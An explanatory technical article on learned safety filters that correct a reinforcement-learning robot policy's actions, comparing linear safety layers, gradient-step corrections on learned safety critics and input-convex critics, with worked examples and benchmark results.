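# Learned safety filters that correct a reinforcement-learning policy's actions by gradient steps on predicted risk

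## Correcting a policy's action before it is executed

A safety filter sits between a robot's controller and its motors, checks each action the controller proposes, and changes those that would lead to an accident. The controller is often a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward for doing well. In one family of filters, a second network estimates how dangerous the proposed action is, and the filter shifts the action in the direction that lowers this estimate fastest. The correction takes little computing time and doesn't change the controller. Roboticists disagree about how much safer it makes the robot. Much of the disagreement stems from a problem in control theory that can rarely be solved in full and that each filter approximates differently.

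### Why a trained policy still collides

A delivery robot crossing a warehouse floor among pallets and people can serve as an example. Its *state* $s$ contains the quantities needed to predict what happens next: its position, heading and speed, and the locations of obstacles. Its *action* $a$ is what it sets at each control step, such as a forward acceleration and a turn rate, within the limits of its motors and brakes. A *reward* scores each step, perhaps with a bonus for arriving and a small deduction for each step on the way. A *policy* $\pi$ maps states to actions, and reinforcement learning adjusts it to maximize the total reward. The *safety cost* $c$ is a separate number that is high when something goes wrong, here 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise.

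Training a policy to maximize reward does not rule out crashes. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that earns a high reward by driving fast, which makes it more likely to hit someone. The obvious fix is to subtract a penalty for danger from the reward, but the right size for the penalty is hard to find. According to *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a small penalty may leave the policy unsafe, and a large one may make it too cautious to explore. In *Differentiable Model Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Mobility at Urban Intersections*, Song (2026) simulated a crowded junction without traffic lights, with up to ten cars and fifteen delivery robots. Adding penalties for coming too close reduced a standard learning method's collision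 rate from 18.5 to 11.2 per cent, which is still far too high for a real street.

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) note in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that even a correct reward function does not guarantee safety, since policies struggle in states unlike those they met in training. Developers can also cap the expected safety cost during training, but Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) object in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that a cap on an average still permits rare catastrophes on individual runs. For instance, a cap of 0.01 collisions per delivery allows an average of ten collisions per thousand deliveries.

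One could also find a policy's failures and retrain it to remove them. Das, Chiu and colleagues (2025) report in *Latent Activation Editing* that even well-trained policies for teams of quadrotors remain vulnerable to collisions among obstacles. They add that retraining to remove these infrequent failures takes substantial resources and may damage skills the policy already has. These drawbacks make it appealing to leave the policy unchanged and correct its output instead.

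### Pass, alter or replace

*The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) defines a safety filter as an automatic process that monitors a running system and modifies its intended action when necessary to prevent a catastrophic failure. The policy whose actions the filter may change is the *nominal policy*, and the action that reaches the motors is the *corrected action*.

The filter can pass a proposed action unchanged, alter it (ideally as little as necessary), or replace it with an action from a separate fallback controller, such as full braking, which may be unrelated to what the nominal policy proposed. Some filters combine all three. The filter in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) passes an action if it can find a safe continuation. Otherwise, it searches for the smallest sufficient change, and if that search fails, it follows a backup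 plan from an earlier step.

Making the smallest sufficient change to the policy's action gives smoother motion than switching to a fallback. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, warn that a filter which only switches between the two can make the robot jerk back and forth, when the policy keeps driving it towards the edge of the safe region and the fallback keeps pulling it away. However, when Krasowski and colleagues trained policies with filters in place on two balancing tasks, a pendulum and a quadrotor, replacing the action worked best on average over five learning algorithms.

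Deciding when a filter should step in is harder, because a crash can become unavoidable before the robot touches anything. A delivery robot that drives at 2 metres per second and brakes at no more than 1 metre per second squared needs at least 2 metres to stop. If a wall is 1.5 metres ahead and there is no room to swerve, the robot will crash whatever it does. Hsu and colleagues therefore distinguish the *failure set*, the states in which something has gone wrong, from a *safe set*, a set of failure-free states that the robot can stay in indefinitely if it acts correctly. A parked robot is in a safe set but can't make deliveries, so the aim is to find the largest safe set. A perfect filter would allow every action that keeps the robot inside that largest set and override all others.

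### Model, critic and gradient

A filter needs to predict what an action will lead to, and there are two common tools for this. The first is a *dynamics model* $f$, which predicts the next state from the current state and action, $s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$. It may come from physics or be a network trained on recorded motion. By applying it repeatedly, the filter can predict a whole trajectory.

A *safety critic* skips the trajectory and estimates the future cost directly:

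$$Q_c(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}c_t \;\Big|\; s_0=s,\ a_0=a\Big]$$

The risk of taking action $a$ in state $s$ is the discounted safety cost one should expect, on average, after taking that action and then following a given policy. The discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes later costs count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a collision fifty steps away adds about 0.6 instead of 1. *Learning to be Safe* (2020) trains a critic to estimate this risk by dynamic programming. The target for each step is the cost observed there plus the discounted estimate for the next step, so high estimates spread backwards from a failure to the actions that led to it. An ordinary classifier would only learn to label single moments as safe or unsafe. The critic's output is the *predicted risk*, which can differ from the true risk.

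The *gradient* of predicted risk with respect to the action, $\nabla_a Q_c$, gives the rate at which predicted risk changes as each component of the action increases. Suppose the policy proposes an acceleration of 0.5 and no turn, and the gradient is $(0.3, -0.1)$, with left turns counted as positive. Accelerating less or turning left would then lower the predicted risk. A *gradient step* subtracts a multiple of the gradient from the action. With a multiplier of 1, the corrected action is an acceleration of 0.2 and a left turn of 0.1. The gradient is computed by backpropagation, which is normally used to adjust a network's weights during training, but here the weights stay fixed and only the action changes.

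### The full problem and its approximations

What should the filter ideally compute? Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues, in *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, write the ideal down for continuous time. In discrete steps it reads:

$$\min_{a_0,a_1,\dots}\ \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\lVert a_t-a_t^{\text{nom}}\rVert \quad\text{subject to}\quad s_{t+1}=f(s_t,a_t),\quad a_t\in\mathcal{A},\quad s_t\notin\mathcal{F}\quad\text{for all } t\ge 0$$

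Here $a_t^{\text{nom}}$ is the action that the nominal policy proposes at step $t$, $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions the motors can deliver, and $\mathcal{F}$ is the failure set. The goal is to change the policy's actions as little as possible, at this step and every later one, while ensuring that the robot follows its dynamics, stays within its actuator limits and never collides.

Wabersich and colleagues explain why this is rarely computable. The policy proposes its actions one step at a time, so its future proposals are not available to the filter. Some starting states have no solution, as with the robot 1.5 metres from the wall. The sum can also be infinite. If the policy pushes towards a wall for ever, every safe sequence needs a correction at every step, and the total can no longer be used to compare sequences. The formula also assumes that $f$ is exact. Hsu and colleagues add a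 disturbance to the dynamics to account for wind, worn motors and modelling error. In the strictest version, the robot must stay safe under every disturbance within stated bounds.

**A finite horizon.** The first simplification looks only $N$ steps ahead:

$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{N-1}}\ \lVert a_0-a_0^{\text{nom}}\rVert \quad\text{subject to the same constraints for } N \text{ steps, and}\quad s_N\in\mathcal{T}$$

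Wabersich and Zeilinger use this form, which comes from model predictive control (MPC), a method that plans a sequence of actions, executes the first and then plans again. Only the present action must stay close to the policy's proposal, so the filter doesn't need to know later proposals. Instead of covering an infinite future, the plan must end in a *terminal set* $\mathcal{T}$ of states already known to be safe indefinitely, such as standing still in a clear spot. This condition makes the filter more cautious. With ten steps of 0.1 seconds each, the delivery robot cannot stop from 2 metres per second, so if standing still is the only permitted ending, no plan exists even in an empty hall.

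**One action and a function.** The next simplification drops the plan altogether:

$$\min_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\ \lVert a-a^{\text{nom}}\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad Q_c(s,a)\le\delta$$

The filter now optimises a single action and uses a function to account for everything that follows. In this version the function is a safety critic with a threshold $\delta$. In a related version by Wang and colleagues, it is a control barrier function, a function of the state that certifies safety and must stay high enough at the next step. Hsu and colleagues show that choosing one action at a time is enough to keep the robot safe forever if the filter knows the largest safe set exactly. A learned critic offers a much weaker assurance, because it estimates average risk under one policy from limited data.

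If the function covers only the next step's cost, the correction ignores later costs. At 2 metres per second, the robot moves about 0.2 metres in a step of a tenth of a second. When it is 1.5 metres from the wall, no available action leads to a collision on the next step, so a 0-or-1 cost gives no warning. Zhang and colleagues constrain the long-run cost $Q_c$ because some actions have long-lasting effects and a bad state may be impossible to leave in one step.

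**Linearisation.** A neural network is a curved function of the action, and the one-action problem can still be awkward to solve in a few milliseconds. Replacing the curve by its tangent at the proposed action gives:

$$\min_{a}\ \tfrac12\lVert a-a^{\text{nom}}\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad Q_c(s,a^{\text{nom}})+g^{\top}(a-a^{\text{nom}})\le\delta,\qquad g=\nabla_a Q_c(s,a^{\text{nom}})$$

This is a quadratic program, which computers solve quickly and reliably. With a single constraint and no actuator limits, the solution is $a = a^{\text{nom}}-\lambda g$, where $\lambda$ is the excess risk $Q_c-\delta$ divided by $\lVert g\rVert^2$, or zero if there is no excess. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham et al., 2018) derived a formula of this kind for a cost model built to be linear in the action. In the running example, with a threshold of 0.1, $\lambda$ is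 3 and the corrected action is a deceleration of 0.4 with a left turn of 0.3. The tangent ignores curvature, so the solution is trustworthy only near the proposed action. The formula also ignores actuator limits, so the corrected action can require more braking than the brakes can produce.

**A single gradient step.** The last simplification drops the constraint:

$$a=a^{\text{nom}}-\eta\,\nabla_a Q_c(s,a^{\text{nom}})$$

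The linearised problem and the one-line formula both move the action straight down the gradient, but by different distances. The linearised problem calculates the distance for each state, whereas the formula uses a step size $\eta$ that the designer fixed beforehand. In the example, $\eta=1$ lowers the predicted risk from 0.4 to roughly 0.3, still well above the threshold, and $\eta=3$ would be about right. In another state with the same excess risk and a gradient twice as steep, $\eta=3$ would move the action four times as far as needed. The formula includes no check that the corrected action meets the threshold.

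Filters differ in how many gradient steps they take to correct an action. Song takes one step, describes it as an approximation to a per-step control problem, and projects the result back onto the permitted actions. With this correction, the collision rate in the simulated junction was 4.8 per cent. Zhang and colleagues take up to twenty steps and cap the change at each one. In *SIGN* (2025), a system for drones that navigate by camera, the filter keeps stepping until the predicted probability of a collision falls below a threshold, usually 0.5. Repeating the step allows the threshold to serve as a stopping rule, but Zhang and colleagues concede that the steps are not guaranteed to converge to the best correction or even to a locally best one.

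### Four views of what a filter needs

Researchers hold four broad views on which of these approximations is acceptable in a safety filter. Dalal and colleagues consider a linear model of the next step's cost sufficient for physical systems whose actions have short-lived consequences, provided the limits leave some slack. Zhang and colleagues, *SIGN* and Song use the gradient of a learned estimate of future risk, which Song computes through a learned dynamics model. A third group, whose methods Wang and colleagues survey, accepts correcting a single action only if the function used to correct it certifies that the robot can stay safe from then on. Wabersich and Zeilinger want the filter to plan several steps ahead and find an explicit safe continuation before it allows an action.

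## The case for a linear model of the next step's cost

Dalal and colleagues built what they believed was the first correction layer to learn its safety constraints from arbitrary recorded data. They wanted a reinforcement-learning agent to run equipment such as a data-centre cooling system without ever crossing a safety limit, even while it was learning. A few months earlier, *OptLayer* (Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana, 2017) had used a quadratic program to find the safe action nearest to the one a robot arm's policy proposed. But engineers had to write the arm's constraints by hand, and an iterative solver had to run at every step. Dalal's team replaced the handwritten constraints with a small network and the solver with a few lines of arithmetic.

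### Why one step might be enough

Long-run danger is hard to estimate from the old logs that plant operators have, because what follows an action depends on how later actions were chosen. In a data centre, those choices came from a human operator or from control software whose logic is hard to write down. Predicting a single step avoids this problem because, given the state of the room and the fan speed, the temperature at the next reading does not depend on who or what set the fan.

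The drawback is that a one-step model can't predict violations further ahead. Dalal and colleagues concede that this could make the approach fail in an arbitrary decision problem, since some actions have long-lasting effects. But they argue that in physical systems the relevant quantities change smoothly, because temperatures follow the heat-transfer equation and vehicles follow Newton's laws. Adjusting the action over one or a few steps can therefore keep these quantities within bounds, even with some inertia, if the filter's limit leaves a margin. For example, an operator who must keep a temperature below 30 degrees might set the filter's limit at 27.

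### From the model to the corrected action

In place of a 0-or-1 safety cost, the method uses *safety signals*, measured quantities such as a temperature or the closeness of a wall. Each signal $c_i$ has an upper limit $C_i$. The model of the next step is

$$c_i(s') \approx c_i(s) + g_i(s)^{\top}a$$

The next value of the signal is its present value plus a weighted sum of the action's components. A neural network computes the weights $g_i(s)$ from the state, so they can vary from place to place in complicated ways, but in any one state the prediction is a straight-line function of the action. Training minimises the squared prediction error over recorded steps:

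$$\min_{w_i}\ \sum_{(s,a,s')}\Big(c_i(s')-c_i(s)-g_i(s;w_i)^{\top}a\Big)^2$$

where $w_i$ are the network's adjustable parameters. Ten hidden neurons were enough for every task in the paper. The variety of the data mattered more than the fit. When the team recorded episodes that each repeated one random action throughout, the network predicted more accurately but the resulting layer protected less well than one trained on a fresh random action at every step. Low prediction error is therefore a poor guide to how well the filter will work.

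They trained the network once, before reinforcement learning began, and saw no benefit from training it further. *SafeRL-Kit* (2022), a benchmark for autonomous driving, updates the linear model alongside the policy because, as it learns, the policy may reach states that the earlier data doesn't cover.

The layer then solves the same kind of quadratic program as before, now with the constraint $c_i(s)+g_i(s)^{\top}a\le C_i$ for every signal. Suppose that exactly one constraint is active, meaning that the solution lies right on its limit. At the optimum, the pull back towards the proposed action must balance the push from the constraint, which is why the corrected action has the form $a^{\text{nom}}-\lambda g$. Substituting this into $c(s)+g^{\top}a=C$ and solving for $\lambda$ gives

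$$\lambda=\left[\frac{c(s)+g^{\top}a^{\text{nom}}-C}{g^{\top}g}\right]^+$$

The superscript plus replaces negative values with zero. With several constraints, the layer computes a multiplier for each and applies only the correction with the largest multiplier.

Take a ball that the policy steers by setting its velocity in two dimensions. Its position, measured towards a slanted wall, is 0.86, the wall is at 1 and the limit is 0.90. The policy proposes a velocity of $(1.0,\ 0.5)$ and the network outputs $g=(0.08,\ 0.06)$. The predicted position is $0.86+0.08+0.03=0.97$, which is 0.07 too high. Since $g^{\top}g=0.01$, the multiplier is 7, and the corrected velocity is

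$$(1.0,\ 0.5)-7\times(0.08,\ 0.06)=(0.44,\ 0.08)$$

The new prediction is exactly 0.90. The projection removes only the motion that creates the danger, reducing the ball's speed towards the wall from 1.1 to 0.4 and leaving its speed along the wall at 0.2.

### Ball and Spaceship

Dalal and colleagues tested the layer on four simulated tasks. In each, an object must stay inside a region, and the episode ends when it leaves. In the two Ball tasks, in one and three dimensions, the policy sets a ball's velocity to chase a target that jumps every two seconds. The ball must stay between 0 and 1 along each axis, and the layer's limits were 0.1 and 0.9. In the two Spaceship tasks, the policy fires thrusters to reach a fixed target, in a corridor or in a diamond-shaped arena. The safety margin in these tasks was 0.05, and the corridor was 1 unit wide. They trained the linear model for each task on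 1,000 episodes of random actions.

The learning algorithm was deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), whose policy network outputs an action directly. The team compared DDPG alone, DDPG with the layer, and DDPG with *reward shaping*, which here meant a penalty for coming close to a boundary. They tried six widths for the penalty zone and kept the best one for each task.

With the layer, the object never crossed a boundary in any of the ten runs on any task. Both alternatives crossed boundaries in a significant share of episodes, and no width of the penalty zone worked well on every task. The layer also gave the highest returns and the fastest learning in the Ball tasks. In the Spaceship tasks, only DDPG with the layer learned to reach the target, and reward shaping did worse than no shaping.

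The Spaceship result depends a lot on how the tasks work. The ship earns 1,000 points at the target and nothing elsewhere, and every crash sends it back to the start. An untrained policy with the layer keeps flying until it happens to reach the target, while one without it keeps crashing first. Reward shaping does not always perform poorly. When the survey *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) added the same layer to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), another standard learning algorithm, a simple penalty near the limits performed just as well after training, and both produced far fewer violations than plain PPO.

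The zero count also excludes pre-training, in which random actions could carry the object over a boundary and end the episode. A real plant would need a backup controller to take over at that point. Dalal and colleagues assume that such a controller exists, with its own conservative limits, and suggest that their layer is also useful because it reduces the number of costly takeovers.

### Four objections to gradient descent

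An obvious alternative is to train an ordinary network on the state and action together, and then move the action downhill on its output. Dalal and colleagues tried this first. They used gradient descent to minimise

$$\tfrac12\lVert a-a^{\text{nom}}\rVert^2+\sum_i\lambda_i\,[c_i(s,a)-C_i]^+$$

where each $\lambda_i$ is now a penalty weight that the designer picks in advance. By their own account it worked, in that it turned unsafe actions into safe ones. They still preferred the linear model, for four reasons, and later filters that rely on gradient steps have had to live with each of them.

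Gradient descent has to run every time the policy proposes an action, and building it into a policy network that is still learning takes complicated code. A linear model gives a closed-form correction that needs a few multiplications. This objection to descent is weaker for a filter that acts only after training, because there is then no need to differentiate through the correction.

A safety signal may respond a hundred times more strongly to acceleration than to steering. The entries of the gradient then differ by orders of magnitude, which makes descent unstable or slow and the step size hard to choose. Zhang and colleagues later limited each step by dividing the gradient by its largest entry and multiplying by 0.05, so that their twenty steps can take an action from 1 to 0. Because the largest change in each step is always 0.05, the last step may move the action further than necessary.

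An ordinary network's output can have many local minima, and gradient descent may settle in one where the action is still unsafe or needlessly far from the one the policy proposed. Durkin, Stolte and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*, addressed this problem for a simulated polymer reactor with a cost network that is convex in the action. A convex function is bowl-shaped, so any minimum that descent finds is also the lowest point. But a convex network can't represent some situations that robots commonly face. If swerving left and swerving right around a pallet are both rated safe, driving straight into the pallet, the average of the two, must be rated safe too.

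The linear model has the same defect in a stronger form, because the actions it allows under one constraint always fill a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. Zhao and colleagues object that most real systems satisfy neither this assumption nor the linear dynamics behind it. In later benchmark tests in *GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023), the linear model worked well for a drone and a three-jointed arm but was inaccurate for a four-legged robot.

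The penalty version takes extra tuning because it needs a weight for every constraint. If a weight is too small, the best compromise still violates that constraint. A filter with a single estimate of overall risk has fewer settings to tune, but its designer must still choose a threshold and a step size.

### Inertia, corners and weak brakes

The linear model has no term for motion that continues regardless of the action, so it predicts that the signal won't change when the action is zero. That is right for the ball, whose action is its velocity, but wrong for anything that coasts. The delivery robot from the earlier example still travels 20 centimetres per step with zero acceleration, and full braking would shorten that by only 5 millimetres.

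The safety margin has to make up the difference, and whether "reasonable slack" is practical depends on the machine. If the signal is the distance to the wall, the filter may not react until the robot has crossed the margin, so the robot needs a margin of about 2.2 metres, with 2 metres to stop and up to 0.2 metres for the step in which it crosses. It would have to keep that distance from everything, even when moving slowly, and could not use an aisle less than 4.4 metres wide. The spaceship managed with a much smaller margin, but its simulator also applied damping, which slows a coasting ship.

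A better signal reduces this drawback. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold*, Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues (2024) point out that a limit on position alone does not respond directly to an acceleration command, so they extend it to include velocity. The delivery robot could monitor the distance that would remain after full braking, which shrinks as speed rises. *CALOS* (Cesareo, Mengozzi and colleagues, 2026), a safety layer that limits how far a quadrotor tilts, instead calculates the coasting motion from physics and adds it to the linear prediction.

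The closed form also assumes that at most one constraint is active at a time. Dalal and colleagues argue that only one obstacle is nearest at any moment, and report that corners caused no trouble in their tasks. In a narrowing aisle, though, steering away from one wall can break the limit on distance to the other. For such cases, Dalal and colleagues suggest either learning one model for the smaller of the two distances or trying every combination of constraints that could be active. Cesareo and colleagues try every combination. With five constraints and three torques to choose, at most three independent constraints can be active together, which leaves 26 combinations to check. *Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning via Closed-form Solution for Log-Sum-Exp Approximation* (2025) merges the constraints into a single smooth one so that a closed formula applies again.

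Actuator limits cause a deeper problem, because the motors may be unable to deliver an adequate correction. The derivation assumes that a solution exists. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Continuous Action Spaces* (Sheebaelhamd, Zisis and colleagues, 2021) dropped this assumption for three simulated agents that had to avoid one another. The layer prevented every collision when the agents started from safe positions and nothing disturbed them. When random disturbances pushed the agents, 56.7 per cent of episodes included a quadratic program with no solution, and the layer reduced collisions during training by only 42 per cent.

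To fix this, they let each limit stretch by an amount $\epsilon_i\ge 0$ and added $\rho\sum_i\epsilon_i$ to the objective, with a large weight $\rho$ of 1,000. The program then always has a solution, which exceeds the limits as little as possible when it can't satisfy them all. Collisions fell by 98 per cent. The softened program can't guarantee zero violations, but it still brakes when braking is no longer enough to prevent one. Even a solvable program does not guarantee a safe next state. Cesareo and colleagues' solver found a solution in every test, but the quadrotor rolled as far as 99.9 degrees, against a limit of 60, when it started far from its intended path.

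The projection can also handle constraints that extend beyond the next step. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) soon applied it to a constraint on long-run cost. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) still uses a closed-form projection but replaces the next-step model with a linearised safety critic.

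## The case for gradient steps on a learned estimate of future cost

A model that predicts only the next step can't detect danger early enough for a robot that coasts, and compensating with a wide safety margin has serious drawbacks. Zhang and colleagues keep the one-step correction but apply it to a learned function that includes later costs. If the delivery robot is 3 metres from a wall and its policy tends to brake too late, a good safety critic already predicts high risk, and a gradient step to reduce that risk shifts the action towards braking while there is still room to stop. Avoiding danger over several steps is an idea from MPC, but here the critic learns to predict later costs during training, so the robot only has to evaluate a network when it runs.

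### Learning future cost from single steps

Nobody can record the infinite sum of future costs that a critic estimates, but the sum satisfies the Bellman equation:

$$Q_c(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[c+\gamma\,Q_c(s',\pi(s'))\big]$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, where the policy $\pi$ picks the next action. The equation turns a long-range prediction into a regression on single steps. For every recorded step, the training algorithm computes a target

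$$y=c+\gamma\,(1-d)\,Q_c(s',\pi(s'))$$

where $d$ is 1 if the episode ended there and 0 otherwise. It then adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between $Q_c(s,a)$ and $y$.

Suppose a recorded run ends when the robot hits a pallet at step 50, and the critic starts at zero everywhere. The first pass over the data raises the estimate for step 50 to 1 and leaves the rest at zero. The second pass gives step 49 a target of 0.99, which is the discounted estimate for step 50. By the tenth pass, step 41 has a target of about 0.91, provided the policy still behaves as it did in the recording. In practice, high estimates spread faster than this because a neural network generalises between similar states. Errors spread in the same way, since each estimate is used to compute targets for others.

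The critic's estimate depends on which policy supplies the next action. Zhang and colleagues use the task policy's uncorrected action. *FAITH* (2026), a method for robots with many joints, instead uses a separate backup network that proposes low-harm actions. Its critic therefore estimates whether the robot could still stay safe by acting well from then on, rather than whether the task policy would crash. *FAITH* treats this output as a practical estimate and not a formal certificate, because discounting and approximation errors distort it.

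Another option is to drop the recursion. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* deals with simulated four-legged robots, whose falls may begin with a slight foot scuff several steps earlier. Its critic is a classifier trained on recorded runs to predict whether the robot will stay up for the next $H$ steps. The labels come straight from the data, so no estimate depends on another, but the critic learns nothing about failures beyond the horizon. With longer horizons, the critic caught more of the delayed falls but was harder to train and sometimes too cautious in unfamiliar conditions.

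### The Unrolling Safety Layer

Zhang and colleagues named their filter the Unrolling Safety Layer (USL), because it lays out the steps of an optimisation one after another behind the policy network. It starts from the policy's proposal $a^0$ and works as follows:

1. Compute the excess risk $[Q_c(s,a^k)-\delta]^+$, with a threshold $\delta$ of 0.1. If the excess is zero, execute $a^k$.
2. Otherwise, compute the gradient of the excess with respect to the action and divide it by its largest entry in absolute value, $Z_k$.
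3. Subtract 0.05 times the result from the action:

$$a^{k+1}=a^k-\frac{0.05}{Z_k}\,\nabla_a\,[Q_c(s,a^k)-\delta]^+$$

4. Return to the start, and after twenty corrections execute whatever action has resulted.

In the running example, the policy proposes an acceleration of 0.5 and no turn, the predicted risk is 0.4 and the gradient is $(0.3,-0.1)$. Each step reduces the acceleration by 0.05 and adds about 0.017 of left turn, which lowers the predicted risk by about 0.017. If the gradient stayed the same, the filter would need eighteen steps and finish with a deceleration of 0.4 and a left turn of 0.3. The linearised formula gave the same result in one calculation. The extra steps help when the critic is curved, because the filter recomputes the gradient at every new action and can adjust to the curvature.

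No term in the update pulls the action back towards the policy's proposal, so the correction stays small only because it starts at the proposal and stops once the predicted risk reaches the threshold. If the predicted risk is still too high after twenty steps, the robot executes the last action anyway. The filter in *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) also takes a fixed number of gradient steps on a learned critic, but if it finds no action that passes the critic's test, a separately trained fallback policy takes over.

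USL also changes the policy, which separates it from a filter that engineers add to a finished controller. Since the gradient steps may not converge to the best correction, Zhang and colleagues want them to start close to a good action. They train the policy to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-Q(s,\pi(s))+\kappa\,\max\{0,\;Q_c(s,\pi(s))-\delta\}\big]$$

where $Q$ is the expected future reward and $\kappa$ is a penalty weight, set to 5. The policy gives up reward only when its predicted risk exceeds the threshold. So the filter receives proposals that are already nearly safe, and has to deal with what the penalty missed.

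### Six tasks and four rivals

Zhang and colleagues compared USL with four other methods in simulation. The first was the linear layer from the previous section. The second, Recovery RL, switches to a separate recovery policy whenever a critic's estimate exceeds a threshold. The Lagrangian method uses no filter and instead raises a penalty on cost during training until the policy stays within the limit. Feasible Actor-Critic (FAC) does the same, but a network sets the penalty for each state. All of them, and an unconstrained reference policy, used the same basic learning algorithm.

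The cost was 1 on any step that broke the task's rule and 0 otherwise. For five of the tasks, the table gives the percentage of steps that broke the rule after training, averaged over five training runs.

| Task | No constraint | Linear layer | Recovery RL | Lagrangian | FAC | USL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeedLimit: a four-legged robot runs below a set speed | 95.34 | 12.73 | 15.10 | 27.17 | 1.07 | 0.63 |
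| Stabilization: a cart balances a pole within tight limits | 12.89 | 6.98 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| PathTracking: a quadrotor follows a circle that leaves the permitted area | 48.40 | 18.79 | 6.22 | 5.77 | 6.33 | 0.17 |
| PandaPush: an arm pushes one cube past another | 12.56 | 6.28 | 0.66 | 6.28 | 3.48 | 0.17 |
| SafeDriving: a car drives through traffic | 3.81 | 2.59 | 2.83 | 1.85 | 0.66 | 0.85 |

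(The linear layer and the Lagrangian method have the same figure and margin of error on PandaPush, which may be a copying mistake.) In the sixth task, a simple robot had to reach a goal among hazard zones. The linear layer barely helped, with 5.17 per cent against 5.41 for the unconstrained policy, while FAC reached 1.84.

USL had the lowest rate on four of the five tasks in the table while still performing them. On PandaPush it scored 0.96, compared with 0.16 for the unconstrained policy. The four-legged robot lost about 30 per cent of its reward, but that task rewards speed, which its safety constraint forbids.

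Zhang and colleagues attribute the linear layer's poor results to the errors of a linear approximation and to its short horizon. The choice of cost matters at least as much, because Dalal and colleagues designed the layer for signals that change gradually, and a 0-or-1 cost does not. Zhang and colleagues chose this cost so that no method would depend on signals designed for one task. The comparison is fair for someone who has only a record of collisions, but the linear layer's results are less relevant to an engineer with a good distance sensor.

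None of the methods was safe during training. The quadrotor broke its limit on 5.36 per cent of all training steps with USL and on 39.44 per cent with the linear layer.

### How much the gradient steps contribute

USL combines a penalised policy with a gradient correction, so its low violation rates can't be credited to the correction alone. Zhang and colleagues tested each part separately. On SpeedLimit, the unconstrained policy broke the limit on 95.34 per cent of steps. The correction alone reduced this to 38.87 per cent, the penalty alone to 5.05 per cent, and the two together to 0.63 per cent.

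Their explanation is that an unconstrained policy proposes actions too far from any safe one. The step limit makes this worse because twenty gradient steps can turn full acceleration into coasting but not into braking.

The critic's training probably also contributes. Its targets are calculated as if the policy's uncorrected proposals will follow the present action. A policy that breaks the limit on 95 per cent of steps has an expected future cost of about 95 at a discount of 0.99, and no change to a single action can bring that close to the threshold of 0.1. The critic can still rank actions, but the threshold no longer works as a stopping rule.

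Correction alone did much better on PathTracking, where the unconstrained policy was closer to safe. It cut the rate from 24.20 to 0.62 per cent, compared with 0.49 for the penalty alone and 0.09 for both. Reward also fell, from about 245 to 212 with correction alone but only to 242 with both. The rates in this test are about half those in the main benchmark, so only comparisons within the test are meaningful.

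The extra computation is modest. On a desktop computer with a graphics card, USL took 2.5 milliseconds per action, compared with 0.5 for the policy alone and 0.8 for the linear layer. That is fast enough for 400 decisions a second. On SpeedLimit, five gradient steps were enough in most states, so a designer could lower the cap of twenty on a slower machine.

### A critic with only one valley

The input-convex network of Durkin and colleagues, bowl-shaped in the action for any given state, has no poor local minima where gradient steps could get stuck. Each layer computes

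$$z_{i+1}=\phi\big(W_z^{(i)}z_i+W_a^{(i)}a+u_i(s)\big)$$

where $z_i$ is the output of the previous layer, $\phi$ is an activation function and $u_i$ is an unrestricted function of the state. The weights that carry the action's influence from layer to layer can't be negative, and $\phi$ must be convex and never decrease. Adding convex functions with non-negative weights gives another convex function, and applying such a $\phi$ preserves the property. The state can therefore move and reshape the bowl freely but can't add a second valley.

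The filter takes one correction step whenever the policy proposes an action. It can use an ordinary gradient step or a Newton step, which also takes the curvature into account:

$$a\leftarrow a-\big(\nabla_a^2\hat c(s,a)\big)^{-1}\nabla_a\hat c(s,a)$$

Here $\hat c$ is the predicted cost and $\nabla_a^2\hat c$ is its matrix of second derivatives. If the predicted cost is $5(a-0.2)^2$ and the policy proposes 0.5, the slope there is 3 and the second derivative is 10. The Newton step subtracts 0.3 and reaches the minimum in one step, while a gradient step with $\eta=0.05$ covers half the distance.

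Durkin and colleagues tested the correction on their simulated polymer reactor, which can overheat uncontrollably. Their data came from conventional controllers of varying quality, with 100 runs for each of three operating scenarios. They trained the convex network and an ordinary one of the same size to predict the reactor's deviation from its target temperature and concentration.

The ordinary network predicted cost much better in the hardest scenario, explaining 99 per cent of the variance against 73 per cent for the convex one. Yet corrections based on the convex network reduced the actual cost more steadily. The two networks' corrections often differed even in whether they raised or lowered the coolant temperature. The ordinary network's gradients were also mostly small, and Durkin and colleagues suspect that it had learned to predict cost mainly from the state. A critic that does this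 can still fit the data closely, but its gradients give a filter little information about how to change the action.

Scores run from 0 for the worst run in the data to 100 for the best. With convex corrections, a policy that only imitated the data rose from 39.5 to 71.3 on average, and from 4.7 to 66.9 in the hardest scenario. A stronger policy, trained by reinforcement learning on the same data, rose only from 92.0 to 92.3. During reactor startup, the stronger policy's average fell slightly, from 98.6 to 96.7, but its worst run improved from 72.7 to 81.1.

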